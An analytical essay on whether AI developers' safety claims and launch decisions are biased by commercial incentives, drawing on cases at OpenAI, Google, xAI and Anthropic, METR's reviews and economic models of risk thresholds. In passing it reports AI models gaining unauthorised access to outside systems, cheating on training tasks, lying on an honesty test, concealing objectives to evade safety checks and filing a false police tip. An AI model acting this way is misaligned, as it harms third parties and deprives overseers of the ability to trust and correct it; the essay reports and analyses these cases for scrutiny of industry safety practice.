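The most contested case is OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity, and Gallagher argues that the company's Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misalignment at that rating. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It told critics that the framework's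 wording was "ambiguous" and that the rule was meant only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. OpenAI said it had no robust way to test for that ability. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

Even if OpenAI was right about what it had meant, it still had to make an assumption about an ability it could not test. It assumed the model lacked the ability, which allowed the launch. The public had less to lose from a delay, so it had more reason to assume the model had the ability.

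Google promises in its Frontier Safety Framework to evaluate any update that brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February, it released a version of its Deep Think reasoning mode that scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later said that further evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think release, Google released a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along, which would mean that the documentation was a week late and the spokesperson's reply was wrong.

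In August 2025, six months after its own deadline, xAI published a full framework barring the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. That is hard to accept as a safety argument, because coding agents can take actions as well as talk. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the limit.

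Fines are unlikely to change such decisions. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, but the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the clearest account of development moving faster than safety checks. By spring, the company was producing reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, faster than its systems could vet them. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed the automated monitors' warnings as false alarms, and flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic suspects that such flaws contributed to the incidents in which Claude models gained access to outside systems. It does not blame a launch date, but the only reason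 to produce the tasks that fast was to train models sooner.

### Delays that cost something

Anthropic also acted on the problem before those incidents. In April it froze changes to its production training environments for about a month and rebuilt its review process. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments and reinstated those environments only after repairing them. In a wider security effort that began the same month, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features.

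Commercial interest partly explains the decisions made in April, because better security also protects Anthropic's models from theft, and a model that learns to cheat on its training tasks is a worse product. Public pressure over the break-ins cannot explain those decisions, because the break-ins happened later, in the summer. After the incidents, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

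That month, Anthropic also held back its Mythos model, limiting it to defensive cybersecurity work at around 40 organisations, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, to give defenders a head start on attackers. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's revenue had by then reached an annual rate of $30 billion. Anthropic gave up sales to everyone else, but this may have been easy because it was growing so fast without them.

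By OpenAI's account, its August pause applied only to reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and lasted two weeks. On 18 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller runs continued so that researchers could check the models' behaviour. OpenAI wrote that securing its research systems had caused "great cost and delays", but gave no figure.

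The company did say that its new monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. This may be a larger sacrifice than the two-week pause, because monitoring uses scarce computers for as long as the company keeps it up.

In July, OpenAI had also paused internal access to a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited use inside the company had revealed failures that pre-release tests missed. The company built new tests and monitoring before restoring limited access. The value of a delay depends on what a company does with the time, since another month of the old tests might have found nothing.

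In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan (2026) observes that the two companies seem to be competing to look the most safety-conscious without slowing down so much that they lose customers. Adler told her that the pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needs pacing that outsiders can predict and verify rather than "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

Most of these delays involved hacking, which had already embarrassed the companies and could hurt them directly. OpenAI and xAI gave narrow readings to rules about misalignment and dishonesty, where the worst harm was still hypothetical. Anthropic's April freeze is a partial exception. With so few cases, the pattern could be chance, but it is what one would expect if companies accept delays most readily for dangers that also threaten their business.

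### What customers can and cannot see

Defenders of the companies reply that commercial success pays for safety. Monitoring and testing require expensive computers and staff, and Anthropic could survive a long delay because of its cash.

This is true but incomplete. Anthropic has promised its suppliers about six times the cash it holds, and much of what it earns if it succeeds will have to go to paying them. Mowshowitz also thinks the company plays down its willingness to bear real costs for safety in its prospectus. If it expected to delay important models, it would have good reason to prepare its shareholders.

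Defenders also argue that customers reward reliability. They do, when they can see the difference.

| Harm | Can the customer see it? |
|---|---|
| Outages and wrong answers | Yes, in daily use |
| An agent that deletes the customer's files or leaks its data | Usually, once the damage is done |
| Help for a stranger who is planning a cyberattack or making a pathogen | Rarely, because the victim is someone else |
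| A break-in during the developer's own tests | Only if the developer or the victim discloses it |
| A model that hides its aims from its testers | No, and the developer may miss it too |
| Flaws that one model introduces into the training of the next | No |

For the harms in the first two rows, *K* can even be negative. A developer that launches a model full of obvious faults loses customers, so it gains by waiting to fix them, and its interests are close to the public's. Customers give it much less reason to wait for tests of the other harms. Some of those harms do come to light. ABC News reports that Philadelphia police said an Anthropic model submitted a false tip in a homicide investigation in July, but the police were in a position to notice.

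The problems in the last two rows may be getting worse. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". It also warned that misaligned models used inside the company could introduce vulnerabilities into the training of future models. Customers cannot reward a developer for avoiding a problem that even the developer might not detect.

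Customers notice price and speed. Axios reported in June that some companies were already reconsidering their AI spending and looking at cheaper models. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, adds that developers have to keep customers from moving to open-weight models, which anyone can download and which can be cheaper to run. A developer that spends a fifth more on monitoring has to absorb the cost or charge customers for something they cannot see.

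Sharma suggests that companies buying AI negotiate for notice when a supplier materially changes the protections it promised and, where feasible, for the right to end the contract. A bank with these terms could leave a developer that weakened its safeguards to meet a launch date. People without a contract would still depend on the bank to care about harms to them.

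## Estimating the size and direction of the bias

Several factors can make a developer's threshold differ from the public's, some by raising it and others by lowering it. The table gives the size of each effect in the worked examples, most of which use illustrative values.

| Source of difference | Effect in the worked example | Likely effect on the developer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses the developer does not bear | Developer's threshold rises from 1% to 9% if it bears a tenth of the loss and keeps the whole benefit, but stays at 1% if it keeps only a tenth | Bolder about disasters too large to pay for but short of extinction | Sound theory, little experience with AI |
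| Private prize | Developer's threshold rises from 1% to 10% if the prize is ten times the common benefit | Bolder | The prize exists, but nobody has measured it |
| Dangerous rivals | Both thresholds rise, and the gap grows from about 9 to 18 points if the developer fears rivals more than the public does | Bolder | Mostly developers' own statements |
| Tolerance of risk | Public's threshold falls from 7.1% to 0.8% if it weighs imposed losses tenfold, while wealth alone cuts a founder's from 4.9% to 0.05% | Unclear | No measurements of founders or staff |
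| Delay and future people | The risk worth taking to avoid a year's delay falls from 0.75 to 0.075 points for someone who gives future people great weight | Unclear, perhaps more cautious | Weak |
| Launch dates | The risk reduction that justifies a four-week wait rises from 0.01 to 0.2 points | Bolder, especially when a rival is about to launch | Several cases, little proof of motive |

Adding up the rows would give the wrong total. A launch date matters because a delay puts part of the private prize at risk, so the sum would count some of the prize twice. It would also include a difference in belief, because the row on rivals reflects beliefs as well as interests.

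The effects are easier to combine as odds. At an actor's threshold, the odds of catastrophe, *p*\*/(1 − *p*\*), equal the gain divided by the loss, so tripling the gain triples the odds and doubling the loss halves them. The three combinations below assume the actor has no rival.

| Assumptions | Public's threshold | Developer's threshold | Developer's threshold divided by the public's |
|---|---|---|---|
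| Prize of 0.5, and concern for future people doubles the developer's loss | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.75 |
| Prize of 2 | 1.0% | 2.9% | 2.9 |
| Prize of 10, and the public weighs an imposed loss tenfold | 0.1% | 9.9% | 99 |

None of these assumptions is outlandish, and they put the developer's threshold anywhere from slightly below the public's to about a hundred times as high. The developer probably accepts more risk than the public would, because the private prize and launch dates both encourage it, while the reasons to expect extra caution are speculative. Any estimate of how much more is close to guesswork, but a threshold about three times the public's seems plausible for founders who already have more money than they can spend but still badly want to win.

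### When the word "safe" is worth acting on

Suppose the public knows only that the danger of a new model is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 50%. The developer knows the exact figure and says either "safe" or "not safe". It wants to go ahead whenever the danger is below its own threshold, so it says "safe" in those cases.

The public can't tell how dangerous the model is, but it can work out that when the developer calls the model "safe", the danger is on average half the developer's threshold. The public should let the developer go ahead only if that average is below its own threshold, which means the developer's threshold must be less than twice the public's.

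| If the developer holds back | Average danger behind "safe" | Public's threshold | Should the public act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds | 5.0% | 1.0% | No |
| A rival builds, and both sides put its risk at 5% | 6.8% | 5.0% | No |
| A rival builds, and both sides put its risk at 15% | 11.4% | 15.0% | Yes |
| A rival builds, and the public puts its risk at 5% but the developer at 15% | 11.4% | 5.0% | No |

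If the developer and the public agree on the rival risk, the developer's word becomes credible once that risk is above about 8%, but the public will still make mistakes by acting on it. When both put the rival risk at 15%, the developer says "safe" at any danger up to 22.7%, and about a third of that range is above what the public would accept.

The last row also shows that the developer has a reason to talk up the danger from its rivals. If it can raise the public's estimate of that danger from 5% to 15%, the public will start to act on the developer's assurances about its own model. Claims that rivals are careless therefore deserve some of the same suspicion as claims of safety.

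The result depends on how dangerous models usually are. Suppose that nine models in ten carry no danger and the tenth has a danger between 0 and 50%. If the developer has no rival, the models it calls safe then have an average danger of about 0.1%, so the public should accept that assurance even though the developer's threshold for danger is ten times its own. Without the assurance, the public would refuse the model, because the average danger across all models would be 2.5%. A developer's assurance may therefore be useful for routine models but not for a model that could well be dangerous.

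A developer also suffers when nobody believes it, because the public then refuses even its safest models. It would do better to commit to calling a model "safe" only when the danger was below 1.5%. The average danger among models it called safe would then be 0.75%, and the public would accept them. But if the developer could break this rule freely, it would also call a model with a 3% danger safe. A safety framework can solve this problem only if the developer cannot rewrite the framework when it becomes inconvenient.

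### Do developers exaggerate the danger?

So far we have assumed that developers want to sound safer than they are. Many critics think AI companies instead exaggerate the danger, either to advertise how powerful their products are or to bring in rules that hurt their competitors. If the critics are right, listeners should discount the companies' warnings and believe their reassurances.

In September, with stock listings and the US midterm elections approaching, the Associated Press asked what Anthropic and OpenAI stood to gain from their warnings about AI. The AP's story, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), reports that the companies appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the AP that talk of existential risk also draws attention away from current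 dangers, such as military AI systems that already kill people.

Karpf makes a more careful version of this complaint, because he accepts that Amodei believes his own warnings. He objects that everything in the September essay on pacing would benefit Anthropic. For example, Amodei wants the government to require all developers to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Karpf expects the company to revise its proposals if they get in its way. He points out that Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public."

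The best evidence for Karpf's view is a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. According to Nathan Calvin, it would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it extremely hard for the federal government to block an AI company's systems. Mowshowitz thought the bill was stronger in some ways than the Frontier Act, on which it was based, but not clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better.

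Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that AI experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. He also shows that the leaders' fears predate their companies. In October 2013, when he did not work in technology, Amodei took part in a long debate about the risk of superintelligence. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he hoped AI organisations could learn to cooperate on safety.

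Alexander adds that a plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb", and recent events support him. Nearly half of Americans want to pause AI development, and Anthropic has had to warn investors that its statements about risk could be used against it in court. This was also an unpromising time to seek federal rules that would hurt competitors. ABC News reports that President Trump sees no need for new AI regulations and calls talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX".

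Alexander's evidence is enough to reject the idea that the companies invented the danger to sell products. It is a weaker reply to Karpf, who never claimed that they did, because someone who has feared AI since 2013 can still draft a law that suits his company.

Both sides may be partly right, because a developer can want more restraint on the industry and less on itself. It would then exaggerate the danger of AI in general and play down the danger of the model it is about to release. A listener therefore has some reason to discount both Anthropic's warnings about superintelligence, which support restraining everyone, and its "low" rating, which supports leaving Anthropic unrestrained. Neither motive would lead a company to publish embarrassing facts about its own models, as Anthropic did when it disclosed the unmonitored agents in its August report.

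### Asking researchers who have less to gain

One way to check for exaggeration is to compare insiders' beliefs with those of unaffiliated researchers. Alexander cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. Most were academics without a company affiliation. Over half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10% or more. There was no consensus on the risk, but 72% wanted safety research to get more priority.

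Evan Hubinger's estimate, above 10%, is more alarming than most of these answers, even though the number is ordinary among them, because it covers only extinction within a decade. Even so, the survey makes it hard to argue that the companies' warnings are far out of line with their field's views.

Academics are not entirely neutral, since some hope to work for the companies and all of them work in a field that becomes more important if AI is powerful. A cleaner comparison would follow the same people as their stakes change. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, left Google in 2023 to warn about AI full-time and put the chance that it would destroy humanity at 10% to 50%. If researchers give the same estimate before, during and after their time at a company, their stake in the company probably has little influence on the estimate. Amodei's early warnings are evidence of this kind, although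 they contain no number to compare with his later ones.

These comparisons measure how dangerous people think AI is, not how much danger they would accept. To find that out, Grace and her colleagues would need to ask researchers inside and outside the companies what chance of catastrophe would make them stop.

### Warnings to investors

A prospectus is a limited check on a company's other statements, because lawyers list nearly every danger in it. American investors can sue over important falsehoods and omissions in a prospectus, so a company may have to pay if it leaves out a danger that materialises, but it loses very little by listing one that never does. Readers therefore cannot tell from Anthropic's warning about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" how likely its directors think such risks are.

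Specific facts deserve more weight than general warnings. Anthropic told investors that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and investors could sue if that were false. Reassuring statements also deserve more weight in a prospectus than in a blog post, because a company can get into legal trouble for understating the danger.

Differences between what a company tells investors and what it tells everyone else can also reveal bias. Amodei has said publicly that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus as playing down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. This could be a matter of emphasis, but the company is telling each audience more of what that audience would like to hear.

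### What METR found at Anthropic

Outside reviewers can compare a safety statement with the evidence behind it. METR first did this for Anthropic in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which assessed the company's claim that two of its Claude models posed a very low risk of sabotage. In a later review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) also used its own measurements of the length of software tasks the model could complete, so it did not depend entirely on what Anthropic chose to share.

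In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. Other evidence, including METR's own tests, persuaded it. One flaw in Anthropic's evidence was that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one in a survey of staff about their use of the model.

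An honest but careless company should make about as many errors that exaggerate the danger as errors that understate it. If METR found 20 errors and 18 of them understated the danger, that would be good evidence of bias, but one miscounted answer is not.

The October review by Jurkovic and colleagues provides a better clue. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A company would withhold such examples if it wanted to look safe, but also if it worried about giving attackers a list of its weak points.

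The clearest difference between Anthropic's public and private statements is in how much it says AI speeds up its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August risk report. Anthropic publicly described the speed-up as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Its central estimate in the private version was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

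METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement was accurate as a central estimate, but it left out the possibility that would worry readers most. A developer with a modest bias would write this way, but so might a company that only wanted a simple sentence.

METR's estimate is too rough to settle whether Anthropic's statement was misleading. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put Anthropic's progress in October at about twice the earlier rate but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.8, which fits Anthropic's public statement.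 However, the two figures measure slightly different things, and METR's covers a later date.

Access to a company's evidence helps only if the evidence exists. In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, Ezell and Bucknall draw on the history of tobacco, drugs and chemicals to describe how firms can obscure risks. A firm can hide test results, which a reviewer with full access to its files could find, but it can also influence which studies anyone carries out.

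METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The split would have been one of the few direct measures of the company's preferences, because computing power used for safety can't also be used in the AI race. Anthropic and METR might still have disagreed about what counts as safety work.

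### Is METR independent enough?

METR took no payment for the October assessment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Karpf doubts that evaluators embedded at AI companies can stay independent. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators do similar work at the next desk for a fifth of the pay, he argues, they will eventually apply for a job at the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, whose fraud the accounting firm failed to stop.

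METR's record is better than that comparison implies. It has repeatedly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate and told readers that the company had redacted most of what mattered. An evaluator that cared only about keeping its access would have criticized less. But METR's criticisms have mostly concerned the quality of the evidence, and it agreed with Anthropic's risk rating in its May, October and November reviews. Either the ratings were about right or METR lacked the information to show otherwise. METR has said that it often had too little information.

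The August report also contains a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model. Even a good review by the product under assessment is a poor substitute for an independent one.

### What employees give up when they resign

Employees who resign in protest often give up or risk money to speak freely. Alexander reports that Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares when he left Anthropic in September. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, even though this could have cost him $2 million. Their willingness to lose money makes it hard to dismiss their warnings as marketing.

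We can't tell how biased AI developers are from the sincerity of their former employees. Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. Almost anyone who believed that would want to stop, so his beliefs alone can explain why he left.

Public resignations are also a biased sample. Employees who think their company is too cautious may leave too, but they seldom say why in public. The sample may miss people who leave in alarm after signing a promise like the one Kokotajlo refused. A confidential survey of all a company's employees would be far more informative than a few open letters.

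### Which costly signals are convincing

The companies can also try to prove their sincerity by giving something up. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes four ways in which a signal can be costly:

- **Tying hands** means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. Anthropic's promise to stop training if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards was an example until the company dropped it in February 2026.
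- **Sunk costs** are built into a commitment from the start, as when a company pays for large testing facilities.
- **Installment costs** come later and continue for as long as the sender keeps its word. The computing power that OpenAI now spends on monitoring is a good example.
- **Reducible costs** come at the start, but the sender can recover them over time. Research that makes AI models easier to understand could fall into this group if it also leads to better products.

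Amodei says Anthropic has made sacrifices, including delaying its Mythos model, refusing to sell to companies based in China and putting 5% of its stock into a public benefit fund. He also says the company argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than California passed. Calvin's counterexamples include an in-house chip design team and a second, weaker safety framework with no binding rules on the internal use of models. Amodei replied that the chip team was ordinary business and that the second framework gave Anthropic necessary flexibility.

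Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's sacrifices were large, but he thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them. Comparing the two lists is also a problem because a sacrifice can distinguish a developer with a small bias from one with a large bias only if the second would lose more by making it.

Suppose one developer has a private prize of 2, another has a private prize of 10, and public trust is worth 0.5 to each. Both would give away 0.3 to gain that trust, so the public would learn nothing from the gift. If a delay reduced the expected prize by a tenth, the first developer would lose 0.2 and the second would lose 1. Only the first would accept the delay to gain trust, so the public could tell which developer had the smaller prize.

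A delay is therefore better evidence of a small bias than a donation of the same value. Giving away 5% of the stock reduces the financial gain from being first by only 5%. Even if the whole prize were money, the developer's threshold would fall only from 9.9% to 9.5%. The delay to Mythos is stronger evidence, though rapid growth made it easier to afford.

A weakness in this reasoning is that trust may be worth more to the developer with the larger prize. If the public's trust lets that developer launch its next model without interference, it may accept an expensive delay now.

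### How economists measured slanted stock advice

Economists have measured this kind of bias in advice about shares. A bank that earns fees from a company's first share sale has a reason to recommend the shares afterwards. Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, compared recommendations from analysts at such banks with those from analysts elsewhere. The shares that the banks recommended to support their own clients later did worse than those that outside analysts recommended.

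That result could mean that the banks' analysts were dishonest or that they sincerely thought too highly of their clients. *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2014) separates the two explanations by comparing analysts' forecasts of a company's earnings with their recommendations to buy or sell its stock. An analyst who is sincerely too optimistic should be too optimistic in both. One who wants to please a client can exaggerate in the recommendation, which small investors tend to follow, and keep the forecast sober for professionals. The study often found this second pattern, especially where analysts had conflicts of interest.

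Outsiders could look for the same pattern at an AI company by comparing its overall rating of a model with its detailed predictions, or its public reports with its private ones. The two versions of Anthropic's August report provide one such comparison. A consistent tilt towards reassurance across 50 of them would be hard to explain as accidental.

The study of bank analysts could also check their advice against share prices within months. AI researchers lack a comparable record of outcomes. Suppose a developer says that each of its models carries a 0.1% chance of catastrophe when the true figure is 1%. With either figure, its next ten releases would probably pass without a catastrophe. It would take about 330 such releases before the record favoured the lower figure by 20 to 1.

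Smaller, more frequent events could provide a partial substitute. A developer could predict how many times its AI agents will exceed their permissions in the next three months, or when a model will reach a particular level of hacking ability. If its predictions were repeatedly too reassuring, outsiders could estimate by how much. But a company might be candid about small incidents and still bias its statements about large ones, because the two kinds threaten different parts of its business.

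### The same behaviour for different reasons

Suppose the public would accept at most a 1% chance of catastrophe from a new model and thinks the chance is 5%, but the developer launches it. The developer may share the 1% limit but believe the chance is only 0.5%, or it may agree that the chance is 5% but accept up to 10%. It launches in both cases, so observers cannot tell from its conduct alone whether it disagrees with the public about how likely a catastrophe is or about how much risk is acceptable.

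A developer may continue because it underestimates the danger, or because its incentives favor continuing even though it judges the danger correctly. Economists call the difficulty of telling these cases apart an identification problem. The two cases need different remedies. If the risk of catastrophe really is 5%, good evidence would persuade the first developer to stop. The second already believes that figure, so only a rule or a change in its incentives would work.

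To separate belief from preference, a researcher needs an event that changes what the developer stands to gain but not how dangerous its model is. A rival's surprise launch is one such event, because it gives the developer more to lose by delaying. If a developer's ratings became more reassuring after its rivals' launches, its interests would be influencing what it said. They might also be influencing what it believed, so this test would not fully distinguish deliberate understatement of the danger from wishful thinking.

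New evidence about the danger can also help. If an outside evaluator finds a model more dangerous than its developer thought, and the developer stops, its earlier decision to go ahead was probably a mistake about the facts. If the developer accepts the finding and continues, its threshold for acceptable risk must be above the new estimate, which would give outsiders a minimum they now lack. But developers rarely state both their risk estimate and their threshold, and they can always say they don't accept the finding.

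### Founders, staff and investors

A company's founders, staff and investors can have different thresholds, so a single estimate of Anthropic's bias may describe none of them. Founders may care most about influence, and many employees about the share price. An investor who owns shares in several AI companies has little reason to care which one is first, but could lose heavily if they all slowed down. Google owns part of Anthropic while building models that compete with it.

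Leaders of the same company can differ too. Alexander quotes the *New Yorker*'s account of a 2017 presentation at OpenAI in which Page Hedley, a policy adviser Amodei had hired, suggested that AI labs form a coalition to prevent a dangerous race. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win. Amodei and Brockman had much the same information about the company's technology, so they probably did not differ only about the facts.

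The preferences of the people who approve a safety statement matter most to its readers. At Anthropic, these people include the Responsible Scaling Officer, whom Brinsa identifies as Sam McCandlish, a co-founder with a large stake in the company. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no such stake. Requiring one of them to approve every risk rating might not make the ratings more accurate, but it would give the public less reason to discount them.
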